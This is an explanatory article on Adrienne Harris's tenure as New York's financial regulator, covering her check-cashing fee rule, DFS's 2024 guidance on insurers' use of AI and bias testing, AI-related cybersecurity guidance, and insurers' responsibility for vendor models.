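# Adrienne Harris on AI oversight, innovation and consumer protection

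## Harris, her office and her view of regulation, 2021 to 2023

Adrienne Harris is an American lawyer who ran the New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS), the state's regulator of banks, insurers and other financial firms, from September 2021 to October 2025. In 2024 DFS published guidance on artificial intelligence in a letter to insurers and a notice on cybersecurity. Harris spoke about both in press statements, interviews and conference talks, though AI was often a small part of what she said. Her remarks about AI rest on a general view of regulation that she had already applied to other subjects, such as check-cashing fees.

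Harris had worked in government and business before she took the post. She began at the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, moved to the US Treasury, and then joined President Obama's National Economic Council, where she worked on financial technology and consumer protection. After leaving the White House in January 2017, she became general counsel and chief business officer of States Title, a start-up later renamed Doma. It sold title insurance, which protects a property buyer or lender against flaws in the seller's ownership. *Adrienne A. Harris*, a profile by her old university, Georgetown, describes Doma as "an artificial intelligence-based insurtech company". Insurance Journal's *Harris Confirmed as New York Financial Services Chief* (2022) mentions only title insurance and settlement services, so it is unclear how much she worked with AI there. She went on to teach at the University of Michigan,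 and she invested in and advised start-ups.

Governor Kathy Hochul nominated Harris in August 2021. Some advocacy groups campaigned for the State Senate to reject her. They objected to her ties to several financial technology companies and to public statements that suggested a "light-touch" approach, according to the New Economy Project (2022), one of the groups. The University of Michigan quotes Harris as responding to the first objection at her hearing by saying that she understood "the tricks that companies play to skirt regulation" and would be a better regulator for it. The Senate confirmed her on January 25, 2022. Nine of its 63 members voted against her (Mellins, 2022, *Former Obama Advisor and Finance Executive Confirmed as New York's Top Financial Regulator*).

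### What DFS supervises, and with what tools

New York created DFS in 2011, after the financial crisis, by merging its banking and insurance departments. In her February 2025 budget testimony, *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2026 Executive Budget* (2025), Harris said DFS oversaw more than 3,000 institutions with nearly $10 trillion in assets. Over 1,900 of them are in insurance. The rest include state-chartered banks, New York operations of foreign banks, credit unions, student loan servicers and cryptocurrency companies. Insurance matters most for what she later said about AI, because in the United States the states regulate it and the federal government mostly does not.

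A superintendent can act on these firms in several ways, which differ in legal force. Regulations are binding. DFS proposes a text, takes public comment and adopts a final version, and a firm that then departs from it breaks the law. For example, New York's Banking Law requires the superintendent to set the maximum check-cashing fee by regulation, and no licensed check casher may charge an individual more, as Kelley (2023), a state trial judge, explains in *Matter of Baychester Payment Ctr. v New York State Dept. of Fin. Servs.*

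The department publishes guidance to explain how it expects firms to comply with existing law. Guidance creates no new duties, so its force depends on the statute or regulation behind it. This limited what Harris could do about overdraft fees. In 2022 DFS issued guidance against certain practices it considered unfair and deceptive, such as charging an overdraft fee on a purchase when the account held enough money at the moment the bank approved it. Harris thought other overdraft fees were also harmful, but in her *Testimony Delivered to the Legislative Fiscal Committees on the State Budget* (2023) she told legislators that DFS lacked sufficiently clear authority over them, and she supported a bill to provide it. DFS proposed a regulation on overdraft fees in January 2025.

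An examination is a routine inspection of a firm by DFS staff. Examiners can list problems the firm must fix, some of them immediately, and check at the next examination whether it has. Serious or lasting violations go to enforcement, which can end in a penalty, an order to change the firm's practices, or restitution to customers. Harris thought the department had relied too heavily on enforcement before she arrived. It had hired no new examiners since 2018, and she said it was better to catch a problem in an examination and fix it there. By March 2025 she had hired almost 200 examiners.

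By February 2025, on her count, DFS had adopted or amended 54 regulations since August 2021, issued 98 pieces of guidance and closed 117 enforcement actions. Guidance was thus far more common under her than regulation, and she did not always distinguish the two when she spoke. Defending DFS against the charge of "regulation by enforcement", in which firms learn the rules only when the regulator punishes someone, she told a Brookings Institution audience in 2025 that the rules and the guidance were there for everybody to read. That is a fair answer on transparency, but it overlooks that a firm can breach a rule directly, whereas a firm that departs from guidance is in breach only if it violates the underlying law.

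### The "false choice"

Harris's central claim about regulation is that protecting consumers and being good for business support each other, so regulators need not choose between them. She came to this view gradually. At Michigan, before taking office, she had criticized the American habit of letting markets run and adding each newly discovered abuse to a "list of no-no's", as PYMNTS reported in *In Adrienne Harris, NYDFS is Getting a Firm but Friendly Crypto Regulator*. She preferred to start with the desired outcome and work back to the rules.

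In her first major Washington talk as superintendent, in February 2022, Harris made only a mild form of the claim that consumer protection and market growth support each other. In the Brookings Institution's *Fireside Chat with Superintendent Adrienne A. Harris* (2022), she hoped that policy could protect consumers and markets while making New York "a great place to do business". On crypto, she called keeping consumers safe without hampering innovation "a hard balance to strike", which implies a trade-off between the two. A year later she was firmer, telling legislators that responsible market growth and consumer protection were "mutually supporting concepts and not competing concerns". She said she had told them so the year before, but this time she also gave a reason, saying that a market grows when customers trust the products and the firms that sell them.

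Harris gave the fullest statement of her view in March 2025, in the Brookings Institution's *How New York Is Regulating Financial Services* (2025). When the moderator, the economist Aaron Klein, asked about her worldview, she said people in finance assume that you cannot both be good for business and protect consumers, "a premise I just fundamentally reject". She conceded that doing both is harder than doing either alone. In Washington she had heard officials talk about bad corporations, and in the private sector she had heard companies complain that regulators did not understand them. She took the New York job partly to test her view, because she could think of no better place to prove it than a regulator that oversees so many industries in the financial capital of the world.

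The claim that a competent regulator can support innovation and protect consumers at the same time nearly describes DFS's job, since the statute that established DFS directs it to help financial firms grow in New York and to respond to the needs of consumers. The more ambitious claim, that each aim advances the other, is about how markets behave and needs evidence.

Harris's best evidence for her view of regulation came from cryptocurrency. New York has required crypto companies to hold a state license since 2015, and some left the state when the rule came in. By 2025, she said, demand for the license was climbing steadily, and companies advertised that DFS regulated them. DFS had also turned away FTX, the exchange that collapsed in 2022. This fits the idea that strict rules earn trust, which brings business. But her account does not separate this effect from other causes. Interest in a crypto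 license presumably also rises and falls with interest in crypto, and she credited part of the change to a larger and better-run licensing team.

### The check-cashing case

Her most detailed example concerned check cashers rather than new technology. These shops turn a paper check into cash on the spot for a percentage of its value. Many of their customers have bank accounts but use the shops because a bank may hold a deposit for days. Early in her tenure, her staff gave her a document to sign that would raise the maximum fee. A 2005 formula increased it automatically each year in line with the Consumer Price Index, the standard measure of inflation, and inflation was then rising fast. Harris asked why the price of cashing a check should follow inflation, since supply-chain problems did not hold up check cashers, and she refused to sign.

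On February 14, 2022, DFS issued an emergency regulation freezing the maximum check-cashing fee at 2.27% of the check. Klein, who interviewed Harris that day, estimated that the old formula would have raised the fee by about 7%. According to Orrick InfoBytes (2022), the department explained that the price index is not necessarily a reliable guide to the costs of one particular kind of business. Staff then reviewed other states' methods, check cashers' costs and trends in the trade, and met with industry, academics and consumer advocates.

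The permanent rule of January 2023 caps fees at 1.5% for government payments such as Social Security, unemployment benefits and tax refunds, and at 2.2% or $1, whichever is greater, for other checks. A customer cashing a $1,000 benefit check would pay at most $15, down from $22.70 under the frozen cap. For an ordinary $1,000 check, the cap fell by only 70 cents. The rule also ended the automatic increase. Check cashers may instead request a higher fee from January 31, 2027, and every five years after that, if they submit five years of figures on their costs and profits. The superintendent may approve, change or deny the request.

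Several check cashers and their trade association sued. They argued that the industry was already shrinking, that many shops ran at a loss, that the new fee would close some of them, and that DFS had used an irrational method and had not published its data. In December 2023 Kelley ruled for DFS on every point, but he did not find that the fee was right or that every shop would survive it. Courts defer heavily to the agency on such rates and overturn one only if it has no rational basis. The judge also noted that no statute guarantees check cashers any particular profit.

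According to the ruling, check cashers charged 2.17% on average in 2021, less than the new 2.2% cap on ordinary checks, which helps to explain why DFS expected the harm to be small. The rule may have changed little for a shop that mostly cashes paychecks, but a shop with many customers on public benefits had more to lose.

Harris told legislators in 2025 that the new fee structure saved New Yorkers more than $22 million in 2022 and 2023; at Brookings she said over $20 million. The two-tier fee did not exist until January 2023, so the savings for 2022 must come from the freeze. The savings are presumably the difference between what people paid and what the old formula would have let shops charge. That is a reasonable comparison, but it does not mean customers paid less than they had before.

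DFS also lowered the minimum floor area for check-cashing shops, which was set by another regulation that Harris's staff came across while studying the firms' costs. The rule dated from a time when examiners had to come in person and needed somewhere to sit. By Harris's account, space is the largest part of a check casher's costs, especially in New York City. Some people warned that check cashers were essential and that she would ruin them. Harris replied that "just because you're essential doesn't mean you get to be predatory", and that DFS was also responsible for the firms' financial health and would put nobody out of business.

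So DFS lowered what customers pay and cut a cost for the firms in the same stretch of work. This is a good example of the more modest of her two claims, but it gives much less support to the idea that the aims reinforce each other. A lower maximum fee moves money from check cashers to their customers, and the check cashers plainly saw it that way, since they went to court. Easing the floor-space rule helped them because the rule had outlived its purpose, and DFS could have eased it without changing the fee. Harris did not tell the Brookings audience how much the smaller premises had saved or how many shops had closed since.

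Harris's description of insurance pricing supports this. Customers want low premiums, but they also need an insurer with enough money to pay their claims. If the regulator holds premiums down too far, insurers leave, as she said they were doing in California and Florida. Customers and insurers therefore both benefit from premiums high enough to keep insurers solvent and in the market, but any increase beyond that is worse for the customer. Harris spoke of "always trying to strike this balance", which seems to me a more accurate picture of her work than the slogan.

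### Fair and unfair discrimination in insurance

Insurance also raises a question of fairness that lending does not raise in the same form, and Harris relies on her answer to it in her later statements on AI. In 2025 Klein put it to her that women are safer drivers and safer borrowers than men, yet an insurer may be able to charge the sexes different prices, while a bank that did so would be in trouble with its regulator. Harris replied that insurance is a business of discrimination "in the truest sense of the word", because it works by sorting people by how likely they are to make a claim. New York law requires that rates be adequate, not excessive and not unfairly discriminatory. She reads the law as forbidding "discrimination that's not related to the risk".

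An insurer may charge one driver more than another if, for example, the first is twice as likely to have an accident, but it is unfair to charge one more when both present the same risk. Harris said that whether a price difference is allowed depends partly on statistics, since an insurer must be able to show a significant difference in risk. It also depends on the legislature, which permits some characteristics in pricing and prohibits others, even if they predict claims quite well.

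Her short definition does not settle the hard case in which an insurer uses a lawful factor that predicts claims but also, in practice, separates customers by race. The price is then related to risk, but a protected group still fares worse. Algorithms that draw on large amounts of personal data make such cases more likely, and the 2024 letter to insurers had to deal with them.

### AI before 2024

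Harris seems to have said very little about AI in public before 2024. Her one clear remark came at a Brookings Institution talk in February 2022, in an answer about diversity in financial firms. She wanted diverse leaders to run business lines, design products and be "kicking the tires on the algorithms" to remove bias from automated decisions. The remark was half a sentence in a conversation of about an hour and included no proposal for a rule or test. Her budget testimony a year later dealt with check cashing, overdrafts, climate risk, drug prices and medical debt, and did not mention AI. Her testimony to Congress in April 2023 was about virtual currency (Harris, 2023).

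## Insurers' use of AI: the proposal and final letter of 2024

In January 2024 Harris published a draft letter telling insurers how she expected them to use AI in underwriting (deciding whether to insure someone and on what terms) and in pricing. DFS calls this kind of guidance a circular letter and does not usually seek comments on one. Kaitlin Asrow, who ran the department's innovation division in 2024 and later succeeded Harris as acting superintendent, told state legislators that DFS sought comments this time because the area was new (Asrow, 2025, *Hearing on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems*). DFS took comments until March 17 and adopted the final version, Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, on July 11.

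### Harris's statements

DFS released each version with a two-sentence statement from Harris. In January, she said that more efficient underwriting and pricing "should never come at the expense of consumer protection" (New York State Department of Financial Services, *N.Y. Financial Services Superintendent Harris Proposes Artificial Intelligence Guidance to Combat Discrimination*, 2024). In July, she cited New York's record of "supporting responsible innovation while protecting consumers from financial harm" and added an aim she had not mentioned in January, "safeguarding the stability of the marketplace" (Finextra, *NYDFS adopts guidance on AI use by insurance firms*).

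Her warning about bias hardly changed between January and July. In January she wanted to ensure that AI did not "replicate or expand" the systemic biases behind past discrimination, and in July she wanted to ensure that it did not "perpetuate or amplify" them. In both releases, DFS listed almost the same four expectations and acknowledged that AI can simplify underwriting and pricing. DFS added only in January that self-learning systems may increase the risk of discrimination.

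The January statement implies that efficiency and consumer protection can conflict, and that protection should come first when they do. The July statement is closer to Harris's usual view that a regulator can serve both. In those six months, DFS relaxed some of the letter's duties and added others, so the changes did not simply favor insurers.

Harris kept the July emphasis in a long interview with City & State New York in December 2024, *New York cracks down on insurance discrimination*. It was mostly about climate risk, home insurance and drug prices, with one question on AI. She described the July letter as a way to ensure "accountability and fairness", mentioned the October guidance on cybersecurity, and said DFS would act as needed "to encourage innovation while protecting consumers". She did not discuss how insurers should test their models, the subject of their most direct complaint.

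### What insurers should show

The letter is guidance and rests on existing law, mainly the ban on unfair discrimination. *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Final Guidance to Insurers* (2024), an advisory from the law firm Alston & Bird, notes that the letter has no effective date and that DFS staff gave no deadline when asked. But DFS can examine insurers on their use of AI, and courts have tended to give the department's reading of insurance law some weight.

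A 2019 letter dealt only with life insurance underwriting. The new one applies to all kinds of insurance and to about 1,960 companies, as Newsday reported. It covers AI systems and external consumer data, meaning information that an insurer takes from outside the usual insurance sources and uses to judge risk or as a proxy for it. Colorado's insurance rule lists examples of such data, including social media habits, purchases, home ownership and education. DFS gives no such list, though it exempts a few familiar sources, including driving records and prescription data.

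Debevoise's *NYDFS Adopts Final Circular on Use of AI or External Data* (2024), a law firm's summary that quotes the letter at length, sets out the tests an insurer should carry out before using a system, regularly afterwards, and whenever it makes a material change.

1. The insurer shows that its data and model are actuarially valid. The data must meet accepted actuarial standards and reflect actual or reasonably expected claims. Each variable needs a statistically significant and rational connection to the risk.
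2. It tests whether the system has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected class, such as people of one race or sex, or on some customers compared with others in a similar situation. If it finds no such effect, this part of the assessment ends.
3. If it does find one, it looks for a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation. Without one, it must change the system and test again.
4. With a good explanation, it still has to search for another variable or method that discriminates less and reasonably meets its business needs. If one exists, the insurer should adopt it and test again. Otherwise it may use the system, but it must monitor it and repeat the search at least once a year.

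Insurers also need to explain how the system works and why each variable has a logical connection to a customer's risk. In the January draft, DFS asked for an "intuitive" logical connection, according to Hilton (2024), in *NY regulators focus on potential for AI discrimination by insurers*. DFS dropped that word from the final version, which should help insurers whose models use real patterns that aren't obvious.

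When a factor predicts claims but also separates customers by race, DFS says the insurer must have looked for a less harmful substitute, as well as showing that the factor predicts claims. Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues at Willkie point out another difference from other rules of the time in *NYDFS Adopts Circular Letter on the Use of AI in Insurance* (2024). Those rules prohibited unfairly discriminatory results, whereas DFS expects an insurer to establish that a system is fair before using it.

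### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a life insurer's model accepts 72% of applicants in one group and 54% in another. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an adverse impact ratio of 0.75, which means the model accepts applicants in the second group three-quarters as often as those in the first.

DFS encourages insurers to use several measures. The odds of denial are about 2.2 times as high in the second group (460 to 540) as in the first (280 to 720). A z-test of whether chance could plausibly explain the gap gives a value of about 8.3, and analysts usually treat anything above 2 as significant.

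The letter sets no thresholds for these measures; DFS left insurers to choose "the appropriate sufficiency thresholds and standards of proof". The insurer must therefore decide whether 0.75 shows a disproportionate adverse effect and be ready to explain its reasoning to DFS. The gap of 18 percentage points would make it hard to argue that the effect is not disproportionate.

The insurer then looks for an explanation and may find that more applicants in the second group smoke, which raises their risk of early death. It must still search for a less discriminatory model. Suppose the current model also uses a score drawn from shopping habits, and a version without that score predicts deaths about as well while accepting 680 applicants in the first group and 610 in the second. The ratio rises to about 0.90, so the insurer should switch to the new version and test it from the start. If the insurer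 finds no such model, it can keep the original, with its ratio of 0.75, and search again within a year.

The ratio in this example compares everyone in each group without adjusting for differences in risk. The American Academy of Actuaries (2024), the professional body for US actuaries, raised this problem in its comments on the draft and suggested measuring only the difference that remains after an insurer controls for other differences between the groups. It also asked when an effect is large enough to matter, because every variable affects protected classes somewhat differently. DFS left that judgment to insurers, so two insurers could get the same result and disagree about whether to go on to the next step.

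The advocacy group Consumer Reports had a different objection to the sequence. In its *CR Comment Letter on NY DFS Circular on Use of AI* (2024), it argued that many models can usually predict an outcome equally well, so a less discriminatory one almost always exists. It wanted insurers to search for that model from the start of development, whether or not a test had found a problem. DFS added the yearly search to the final letter but kept the order of the steps, so an insurer that finds no disproportionate effect never has to look for a fairer model.

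### Boards, records and customers

The letter makes the insurer's board responsible for overseeing AI and external data, though the board may delegate work to committees and senior managers. Managers run the systems day to day, assign qualified staff and act on problems. Managers or the board should approve written policies at least once a year. Some commenters wanted lighter duties for boards, but DFS refused. Mayer Brown's law firm summary, *New York State Department of Financial Services Adopts AI Guidance* (2024), reports that the department said it was holding boards responsible for overall outcomes, in line with its long-standing approach.

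Insurers should keep an inventory of every AI system they use, are developing or have recently retired. For each system, they should record how it works, where its data come from, what they have changed and how they test it. The tests should include an annual check for drift, a gradual change in a model's results that can occur, for example, when the model keeps learning from new data. Insurers remain responsible for systems they buy from vendors.

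Insurers should tell customers whether they use AI or outside data in underwriting or pricing, and that customers have the right to ask which data led to a decision. If an insurer refuses coverage or charges more, it must give specific reasons and identify the source of its information, even if a vendor's algorithm is secret. Life insurers often offer a faster application process that relies on outside data instead of a medical examination. If an applicant does not qualify for it, the insurer should explain why within 15 days, a deadline that DFS added in July.

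DFS also changed its requirement on proxies, data that stand in for a protected characteristic, as someone's taste in music might for race. The draft required insurers to demonstrate that outside data did not act as an unlawful proxy. Under the final letter, they must evaluate how far the data correlate with a protected class and, if they correlate, consider whether a legitimate business necessity requires their use. This duty is softer, but its scope is still unclear. The American Academy of Actuaries had asked DFS to distinguish data that predict claims only because of their link to race from data that correlate with race but also predict claims in their own right, and DFS did not clearly do so. Debevoise reads the letter as aimed at the first kind, but acknowledges that others may read it more broadly.

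### The dispute over testing

In October 2024 Harris told a banking conference that people had complained the testing would be too onerous, American Banker's *Don't blame vendors for AI bias, Adrienne Harris tells bankers* reported. She replied that she had done that kind of testing, with a diverse team, at an AI insurance company she had helped lead. She presumably meant Doma. In March 2025 she described a stronger complaint at an event held by the National Community Reinvestment Coalition, a fair-lending group. According to the transcript, *A Conversation At The 2025 Just Economy Conference*, insurers had asked how they could possibly test, and DFS had answered that there were "plenty of statistical methodologies".

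Her experience is good evidence that some insurers can do such testing, but weaker evidence of what it would cost others. A start-up that builds its own models is likely to employ people who can test them, while a small, older insurer may license a model and have no such staff. Title insurance is also unusual because the risk depends mostly on a property's ownership records and much less on the customer's characteristics. Harris did not say which groups the company had compared, what it had found or what the work had cost.

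DFS gave small insurers some flexibility by asking each firm for an approach that suits its business and the risks of its systems. However, Debevoise doubted that an insurer could skip statistical testing even for a low-risk use, and warned that testing might require significant investment. Small insurers also have fewer applicants to compare. If the model in the example had accepted 36 of 50 people in one group and 27 of 50 in the other, the ratio would still be 0.75, but the z-value would fall to about 1.9, too low to rule out chance by the usual standard.

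Missing data was the harder problem for many insurers. They often do not know their customers' race, and in 1964 New York banned questions about race, color, creed and national origin on insurance forms. Some commenters therefore argued that insurers could not test at all. Workforce Bulletin's *Insurers in the Crosshairs, Part II* reports that DFS rejected this argument but said insurers need to test only for protected classes that they can identify from data they already have or can reasonably infer using accepted statistical methods. DFS does not expect them to collect more data.

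One such method estimates the likelihood that a person belongs to a particular racial group from their surname and where they live. DFS mentioned it without endorsing it. Harris was therefore right that methods exist, at least for race, but they produce only estimates. The American Academy of Actuaries asked for guidance on how errors might change an insurer's conclusions. It also noted that some classes, such as creed and gender identity, are difficult to identify. The concession makes testing possible by leaving out people whom insurers cannot identify, so an insurer may never discover discrimination against them, even though it remains unlawful.

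The Academy found pricing easier to test than underwriting. An insurer can compare claims with premiums for customers of different races and see whether one group pays too much for its risk. The Academy was unsure how to run an equivalent test on decisions to accept or refuse applicants. An insurer has no later claims from the people it refused, so it cannot easily check whether it judged them correctly. Harris's general remark about statistical methods does not address this difficulty.

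### Underwriting and pricing only

Both consumer advocates and insurers welcomed parts of the letter. Chuck Bell of Consumer Reports told Newsday that insurers might need to reconsider how they use body mass index, a ratio of weight to height. Life insurers have acknowledged using it, although its developers relied almost entirely on data from white patients. Eric Linzer, head of the New York Health Plan Association, an insurers' trade group, supported the letter's flexibility. He also said that health plans do not commonly use AI for underwriting and pricing. They have used it to check claims for fraud and to identify gaps in patients' care, two uses the letter does not cover.

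Consumer Reports had asked DFS to go further for this reason. Its comments cited a lawsuit alleging that State Farm's fraud-detection software had a disparate impact on Black customers, meaning that it produced markedly worse results for them even if it did not use race directly. The letter's tests do not apply when insurers use AI for fraud checks, claims or marketing, although existing law still does. Harris later described this limit as a deliberate choice to start with a narrow area.

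Colorado's rule covers more of an insurer's work than New York's letter. It applies to what the Colorado Division of Insurance calls "any insurance practice", which can include marketing and claims. When Harris issued her letter, the rule covered only life insurers, but the Division's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) extended it to private car and health insurers from October 2025. The rule is also narrower than New York's letter because it applies to algorithms only if they use external consumer data. Colorado had also planned to prescribe its own statistical tests, but Debevoise was still advising insurers to watch for them in *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025), more than a year after New York's letter.

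The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings together the state regulators, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023 for states to issue themselves. It covers every stage of the insurance business and asks insurers for a written program to govern their AI. About half the states had adopted it in full or in part by April 2026, according to *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails* (Hilton, 2026). Birny Birnbaum, director of the consumer group Center for Economic Justice, preferred New York's approach. He said in January 2024 that Harris's draft was what the commissioners "should have produced", because it acknowledged that historical data can carry racial bias and directed insurers to test for it.

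## AI-aided attacks and vendor models: October 2024

On October 16, 2024, three months after the letter to insurers, DFS published guidance on AI and cybersecurity for every firm it licenses, including banks and crypto companies. Harris said in a statement that AI had helped businesses detect and respond to threats, but had also let criminals work "at greater scale and speed". American Banker's *New York's top banking cop issues warning about AI's security risks* reported that she promised to keep security standards rigorous while allowing "the flexibility needed to address diverse risk profiles".

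### Four risks and six controls

DFS named two risks from attackers. The first is social engineering, which means tricking people instead of breaking into software. DFS gave the example of a clerk in the Hong Kong office of a multinational company who joined a video call in February 2024. Everyone else on the call, including the chief financial officer, was a deepfake, an AI-generated imitation of a real person. The clerk sent the fraudsters $25 million in 15 transfers. The second risk is that AI speeds up ordinary hacking. It can scan for weak points, help write malicious software and, once an attacker is inside a system, identify which data to steal.

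The other two risks come from a firm's own use of AI. AI tools often need large amounts of customer data, so thieves have more to gain from a break-in. Firms also tend to gather that data through vendors, and an attacker who gets into one vendor's systems may use them to reach the firm.

DFS said the guidance "does not impose any new requirements". It explains how to apply Part 500, the department's 2017 cybersecurity regulation, which was the first of its kind in the United States, according to Insurance Journal (2024). The table pairs each control with the duty behind it, drawing on American Banker's report and two law firm summaries, Inside Privacy's *NYDFS Issues Industry Guidance on Risks Arising from Artificial Intelligence* and Mayer Brown's *New York State Department of Financial Services Issues Industry Letter* (2024).

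| Control | Existing duty under Part 500 | How DFS applies it to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment and plans | Assess cyber risks every year, build the security program on the result, and keep and test plans for incidents | Cover deepfakes, the firm's own AI and its vendors' AI; include AI in reports to the board |
| Vendors | Have written policies on the security of vendors that can reach the firm's systems or data | Consider how AI threatens each vendor; seek extra contractual promises from vendors that use AI |
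| Access | Use multifactor authentication, which asks for two kinds of proof of identity (for all users from November 2025) | Consider physical security keys or digital certificates instead of text messages, voice or video |
| Training | Train all staff every year, including on social engineering | Teach staff about deepfakes and how to verify an unexpected request for money |
| Monitoring | Watch user activity, email and web traffic, and look for new weaknesses | Consider watching for attempts to extract confidential data through AI tools, and stopping staff from putting it into public ones |
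| Data | Delete data the business no longer needs; keep an inventory from November 2025 | Start the inventory now if the firm uses AI, and list the systems that rely on it |

DFS was right that it had added no legal duty, but some items in the last column were already required and others were only recommended. DFS said that risk assessments "must" take deepfakes into account, because Part 500 already requires firms to assess the threats they face. On that reading, a firm that ignores deepfakes is breaking the regulation, while one that still sends login codes by text message is only not following a recommendation. The data inventory comes closest to a new duty, because DFS wanted firms using AI to start one a year before the regulation required it. Mayer Brown called this "a step further" and expected the guidance to influence how DFS judges firms' security programs.

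The guidance also has a firmer legal basis than the letter to insurers, because Part 500 explicitly imposes duties on training, access and vendors. The letter's detailed testing procedure rests mainly on a general ban on unfair discrimination.

### Attack and defense

In March 2025, Harris told the fair-lending group NCRC that a large cybercrime used to take a nation state, but that with the help of AI the culprit could now be "an individual in your garage". This exaggerates how hard such crimes used to be, since criminal gangs with no state behind them were carrying out large ransomware attacks well before 2024. DFS was more careful, saying that AI gave attackers a "lower barrier to entry", so that less skilled people could launch attacks and skilled ones could work faster. Security Boulevard's *NYDFS to Financial Sector AI Is No Longer Just an Innovation Risk* (2026), written after DFS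 had returned to the subject, likewise describes AI mainly as making existing threats faster, more realistic and easier to carry out.

Harris also said that firms can use the same technology to protect themselves. DFS listed uses such as reviewing security logs, spotting unusual behavior, predicting threats and speeding up recovery after an attack. She told the NCRC audience that the department had "really tried to show the balance of the benefit and the risk". But the six controls are all ways to limit risk, and DFS only encouraged firms to explore AI for defense. That division is sensible because a bank that wants to avoid losses already has a reason to buy better detection tools.

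She was also concerned about whether firms had people who understood the technology. Lawtrades' *The Cybersecurity Threat of AI* repeats her remarks to the Wall Street Journal that a firm needed "the right expertise in-house" or should seek it from outside parties.

### "It was our vendor who wrote the algorithm"

Harris spoke at American Banker's Most Powerful Women in Banking conference in New York the following week, on a Tuesday that must have been October 22. Much of the conversation was about security, and she also mentioned agentic AI, which can carry out actions for a user. On bias, she said that if an algorithm discriminates, it would not be enough for a firm to answer that "it was our vendor who wrote the algorithm" and that the firm does not know how it works. American Banker reported her view that New York and other states already had well-established frameworks for managing vendors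 that covered generative AI.

Harris repeated the point to NCRC in March 2025 while describing the letter to insurers. DFS expected insurers to answer for the companies they contract with, and she said, "It will not be okay to say, well, we hired a vendor."

Under the 2024 circular letter, the duty to comply with antidiscrimination law stays with the insurer "at all times", according to Workforce Bulletin. The insurer must understand any tool it uses in underwriting or pricing, including one built by a vendor, and needs written standards for buying and using such tools. Gaul and Potesky (2024) explain in *What's In NYDFS Guidance On Use Of AI In Insurance* that the insurer may not rely solely on a vendor's assurance that a product is fair, or on the fact that the product is proprietary.

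Part 500 also has a section on vendors, which covers their security. Its text, in Justia's *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations*, requires a firm to assess the risks its vendors pose, set minimum security practices for them, investigate them before hiring them and check them periodically. Where relevant, the firm's policies must also cover vendors' access controls and encryption, notice of security incidents, and contractual promises about security. The section does not address whether a vendor's model treats people fairly.

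The circular letter does not apply to banks, and the vendor section of Part 500 would not help a customer whom a bank's lending model had treated unfairly. Her October warning to bankers therefore has to rest on the laws against discrimination in lending. DFS has a consumer examination unit that checks whether institutions lend without discriminating, as she told NCRC, so she had the means to follow up. But the existing frameworks for managing vendors cover less than her remark suggested.

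### Licensing a secret score

Suppose a life insurer wants to license a score that rates each applicant from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning lower risk. The vendor will not disclose the formula but offers a letter stating that it has tested the score and found no bias.

The insurer can ask for the vendor's test results, the sources of its data and a list of the variables. It needs the list so that it can explain how each variable relates to an applicant's risk. The exact weights may be less important. Sullivan & Cromwell's *NYDFS Draft Guidance on Use of AI in Insurance Underwriting and Pricing* (2024) concluded from the draft that insurers would need "a significant level of understanding" of how a vendor's system works. DFS did not say exactly how much is enough, so an insurer that knows the variables but not the formula can argue that it understands the system well enough, though it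 would have very little basis for that argument if it knew neither.

An insurer can learn a good deal about a model without examining how it works. Several of the measures DFS suggested, which Debevoise lists, require only the model's results and an estimate of each person's group. For example, if the average score is 62 in one group and 54 in another, and scores in both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20, the standardized mean difference is 8 divided by 20, or 0.4. If the insurer rejects everyone below 40, it turns away about 14% of the first group and 24% of the second.

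An insurer can also check the score against claims. Among customers with scores between 50 and 60, perhaps 8% of the first group and 6% of the second die within the period that the score is meant to predict. The score then overstates the second group's risk relative to the first's. A life insurer may wait years for enough deaths to make this comparison, so it would probably have to start with the vendor's historical data.

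Outputs are less useful for explaining why a gap exists. The insurer could submit invented applicants who differ only in one detail, such as ZIP code, and see how much the score changes. This test fails if the vendor looks up each person's records itself, because an invented person has none. The insurer also cannot rebuild the model without a suspect variable, which makes it harder to look for a less discriminatory alternative. It could still try a different cutoff, compare the score with a rival vendor's, or drop the score and see how well its other information predicts deaths.

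The contract can fill some of these gaps. In the final letter, DFS added that insurers should obtain the right to audit the vendor or receive reports from qualified auditors, and should require the vendor to cooperate with regulators' inquiries. It borrowed these terms from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners' model bulletin. An outside auditor could inspect the formula under a confidentiality agreement and report to the insurer, so the vendor would not have to reveal it to customers. The insurer would also be wise to require notice of any change to the model, so it knows when to test again. If the vendor holds applicants' private data, the contract should also include the security terms in Part 500.

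The insurer also needs enough information to give rejected applicants specific reasons. JD Supra pointed out that this may be difficult when two or more factors combine to produce the decision. The vendor would probably have to supply, with each low score, the data that lowered it most. DFS expects insurers to have procedures for reporting errors in that data to vendors and correcting them. The American Academy of Actuaries suggested that insurers instead tell applicants how to contact the vendor, because people know their own records best.

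If the vendor refuses all of this, the insurer should not use the score for underwriting or pricing, because a reassuring letter from the vendor is not enough to show that the score is fair.

### Responsibility and bargaining power

The case for holding the insurer responsible is strong. The insurer chose the score and makes the decision, and DFS can examine it or demand a special report. The vendor may have no New York license. If insurers could blame their vendors, they would have a reason to buy questionable models instead of building them, and DFS might have nobody to hold to account. The Academy, whose members often have to rely on other people's models, supported the draft's section on overseeing vendors and said it matched actuaries' professional duties.

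Insurers are responsible for the vendor models they use, but not all of them have the bargaining power to negotiate contract terms. A large insurer can threaten to take its business elsewhere, while a small one may have to accept a standard contract. DFS seems to have recognized this, since it asks for audit and cooperation terms only "where appropriate and available". But the duty to understand the model has no such exception, so a small insurer that cannot get those terms must still understand the score or do without it, even if larger competitors are using it. Auditors' reports may be the best solution, because one good audit could serve many of a vendor's customers. Seeking outside expertise, as Harris suggests, would also help, although the insurer would then have to judge the expert's work.

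DFS took the same position on security after she left. On October 21, 2025, it issued guidance on vendors under Part 500, and Asrow, by then acting superintendent, said firms were "still ultimately accountable" for protecting consumers, according to Insurance Journal (2025). McDermott's *NYDFS clarifies expectations for third-party cyber risk management* lists contract terms DFS suggested, including access controls, encryption and notice of security incidents. *NYDFS Puts Third Party Service Providers Under Regulatory Spotlight* (Charfoos, Reed and Berkowitz, 2025) points out that the guidance also applies to firms with a limited exemption from Part 500 if their vendors can access private data.

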